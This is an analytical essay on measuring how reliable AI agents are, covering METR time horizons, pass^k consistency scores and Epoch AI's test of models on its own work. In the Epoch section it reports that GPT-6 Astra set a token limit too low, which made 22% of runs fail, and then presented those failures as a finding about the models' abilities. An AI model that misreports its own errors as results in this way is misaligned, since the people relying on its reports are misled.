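The 80% horizon is closer to what Kokotajlo had in mind, since few people would call an agent dependable if it failed half its tasks. It is much shorter than the 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) collected METR's figures for several models when GPT-5 came out. The table adds METR's original 50% figure for Claude Opus 4.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
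|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.23 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |

These figures come from the older set of tasks, on which GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Under Ord's half-life model, the 80% horizon would be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for GPT-5.

GPT-5's success therefore depended less on task length than Ord's model of a constant failure rate assumes. It did worse than the model predicts on short tasks and better on long ones. The curve through both of its readings has a β of about 0.81, which gives it a 26% chance of success on eight-hour tasks, compared with 9% under a constant rate.

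This doesn't show that GPT-5 made more mistakes early in a task than later, because a mix of easy and hard tasks, or errors in the recorded times for humans, can produce the same pattern. If a task recorded as taking 20 minutes would really take most people two hours, the agent's failure looks like a failure on a short task.

A small change in the success rate can also move the 80% horizons in the table a long way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. All three 80% horizons fall in this flat range, so the drop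 in the ratio from 0.23 to 0.18 is too small to show that the gap was growing.

According to METR, the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. If that continues, the 80% horizon will stay about the same number of doublings behind the 50% horizon. A ratio of 0.18 between the two puts the lag at about 2.5 doublings, or nine months at the current rate. If the best agents complete a task half the time, the best agents nine months later would complete it 80% of the time.

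"All the time" is a stricter standard than 80%, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. The estimate would also depend heavily on the choice of curve, as Ord found.

### Solving the same task every time

A time horizon doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks in every attempt or unpredictably on all of them. This matters to anyone who wants to hand over a recurring job. They can find out which jobs the agent does well if it always fails on the same ones, but if its failures are unpredictable, it could fail at any job.

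The benchmark tau-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues released in 2024, measures this with a score called pass^k. The agent acts as a customer-service representative who must follow a company's rules while another model plays the customer. pass^k is the probability that the agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If it has made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the estimate for that task is

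C(c, k) / C(n, k),

the number of ways to choose k attempts from the successful ones, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all of them. With 6 successes in 8 attempts and k = 4, this is 15/70, or 21%.

GPT-4o solved fewer than half of the tasks on average. On the retail tasks, its pass^8, the chance of solving the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25%. These results are more direct evidence than a time horizon that the agents of 2024 couldn't do an ordinary job acceptably every time. The conversations were also short compared with the runs on which agents drift.

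For an agent that succeeds half the time on average, pass^6, the chance of succeeding on all six attempts at a task, can range from 1.6% to 50%, depending on how consistently it solves the same tasks. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on each mixed task, its pass^6 would be about 34%. So GPT-5's successes were fairly consistent, and most of its failures were on tasks it never solved.

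Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks in METR's older set that would take people more than eight hours, but only four of them reliably. It solved the other ten on some attempts and failed on others. These mixed results closely match Kokotajlo's description, although the tasks are far harder than anything he expected of agents in 2024.

This inconsistency matters less when a good automatic test can tell successes from failures, because a company can then run the agent several times and keep an attempt that passes. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of six succeeds 98% of the time. Without a test, a person has to check all six, which may take almost as long as doing the job.

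### Work that needs judgment

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update included some tasks that a program can't score. In one, models had to design a new AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

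Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar". But the update contains few tasks of this kind, so it gives little basis for predicting how fast models will improve at them.

Low scores here are not evidence of drift, because an agent can remember the assignment, work on it from start to finish, and still propose an evaluation that no researcher would want to run. Longer runs and better notes might not help, since the agent may be unable to tell a good design from a poor one.

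### Epoch AI's test on its own work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested six models on work that its own employees do regularly. The tasks fell into five categories, including graphic design and planning research projects, and the models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Each task had a list of requirements that Epoch would also apply to a person's work, and a model had to meet all of them before Epoch would consider the task safe to automate.

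In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. They may have met mainly the easier requirements, so they were not necessarily two-thirds of the way to doing the job. Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

While running a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This looks like accumulated error rather than goal drift, since the agent was still working on the assigned experiment. It may have lost track of the limit, but it could equally have remembered the limit and misunderstood its effect.

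Other failures were unrelated to long chains. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. Models also suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments. They generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. Hong and colleagues describe no case of gibberish.

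Epoch dropped a basic charting exercise as too easy because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that step, which is useful even if the model sometimes gets it wrong, because an employee can check a simple chart at a glance.

Epoch tested newer models in November, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard. They included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. These models can do much of the work, but on the tasks in this test, a person still has to revise their output before Epoch can accept it.

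### How far to trust the horizons

METR's estimates for the longest tasks are based on little data. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 set would take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. It had doubled the number of long tasks, which lowered the upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate, but METR still called the intervals very wide. The November update has longer tasks, but most of its human times are also estimates.

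*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how uncertainty in the human completion times affects the results. METR averages the times of successful attempts only. Taking failed attempts into account raised models' horizons by 28 to 47%, and a plausible systematic error in the times could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because multiplying all the human times by the same number changes every model's horizon by the same factor, which doesn't affect the growth rate.

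An error that grows with task length would affect the growth rate of models' horizons. If METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, they finished sooner than typical professionals would have, so the measured horizons of newer models are too short. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

The choice of tasks affects the results more than the analysis of the human times does. When METR switched to its new set of tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%. METR attributes the faster trend to a slightly different mix of difficulty and considers the new set better overall.

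The growth might also be partly an artefact. *How to game the METR plot* points out that developers are trying to improve on the kinds of task METR uses, and that METR mainly adds models it expects to advance the frontier. It also argues that, with a logistic curve, solving one more task is almost enough to keep a new model on the exponential trend. This last claim is too strong. With few long tasks, one extra success can move the horizon a lot, but the curve doesn't determine when a model achieves that success. If new models stopped solving more tasks, or if each further gain took twice as long to arrive, the doubling time would lengthen.

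Training on similar tasks is a more serious concern, because it could raise the horizon without improving agents as much at other work. METR keeps some of its tasks private, which prevents models from learning the answers but not from practising on similar tasks. It has also found that horizons grow exponentially in other fields, though their lengths vary widely, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

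METR largely accepts the objection that automatically scored tasks differ from most real work. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can judge. In METR's studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and they succeeded substantially less often when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

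Figures from inside AI companies suggest how large the difference could be. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares models' horizons on OpenAI's and Google's own work tasks with METR horizons estimated from the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the horizons on the companies' tasks were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. The estimated METR horizons were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. The horizons in Kokotajlo's later scenario, *AI 2027*, were more than 100 times as long as those on the companies' tasks.

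Part of this difference may come from who is timed. METR times professionals who are new to the project, compares them to new hires or freelancers, and says that its times probably overestimate how long an expert who knew the context would need. A bug that takes a newcomer a day might take the person who wrote the code an hour. If the companies' figures use the time their own staff would need, that bug would count as an eight-hour task for METR and a one-hour task for the companies. Adjusting for a factor of eight would still leave a fourfold gap at OpenAI and a fivefold one at Google.
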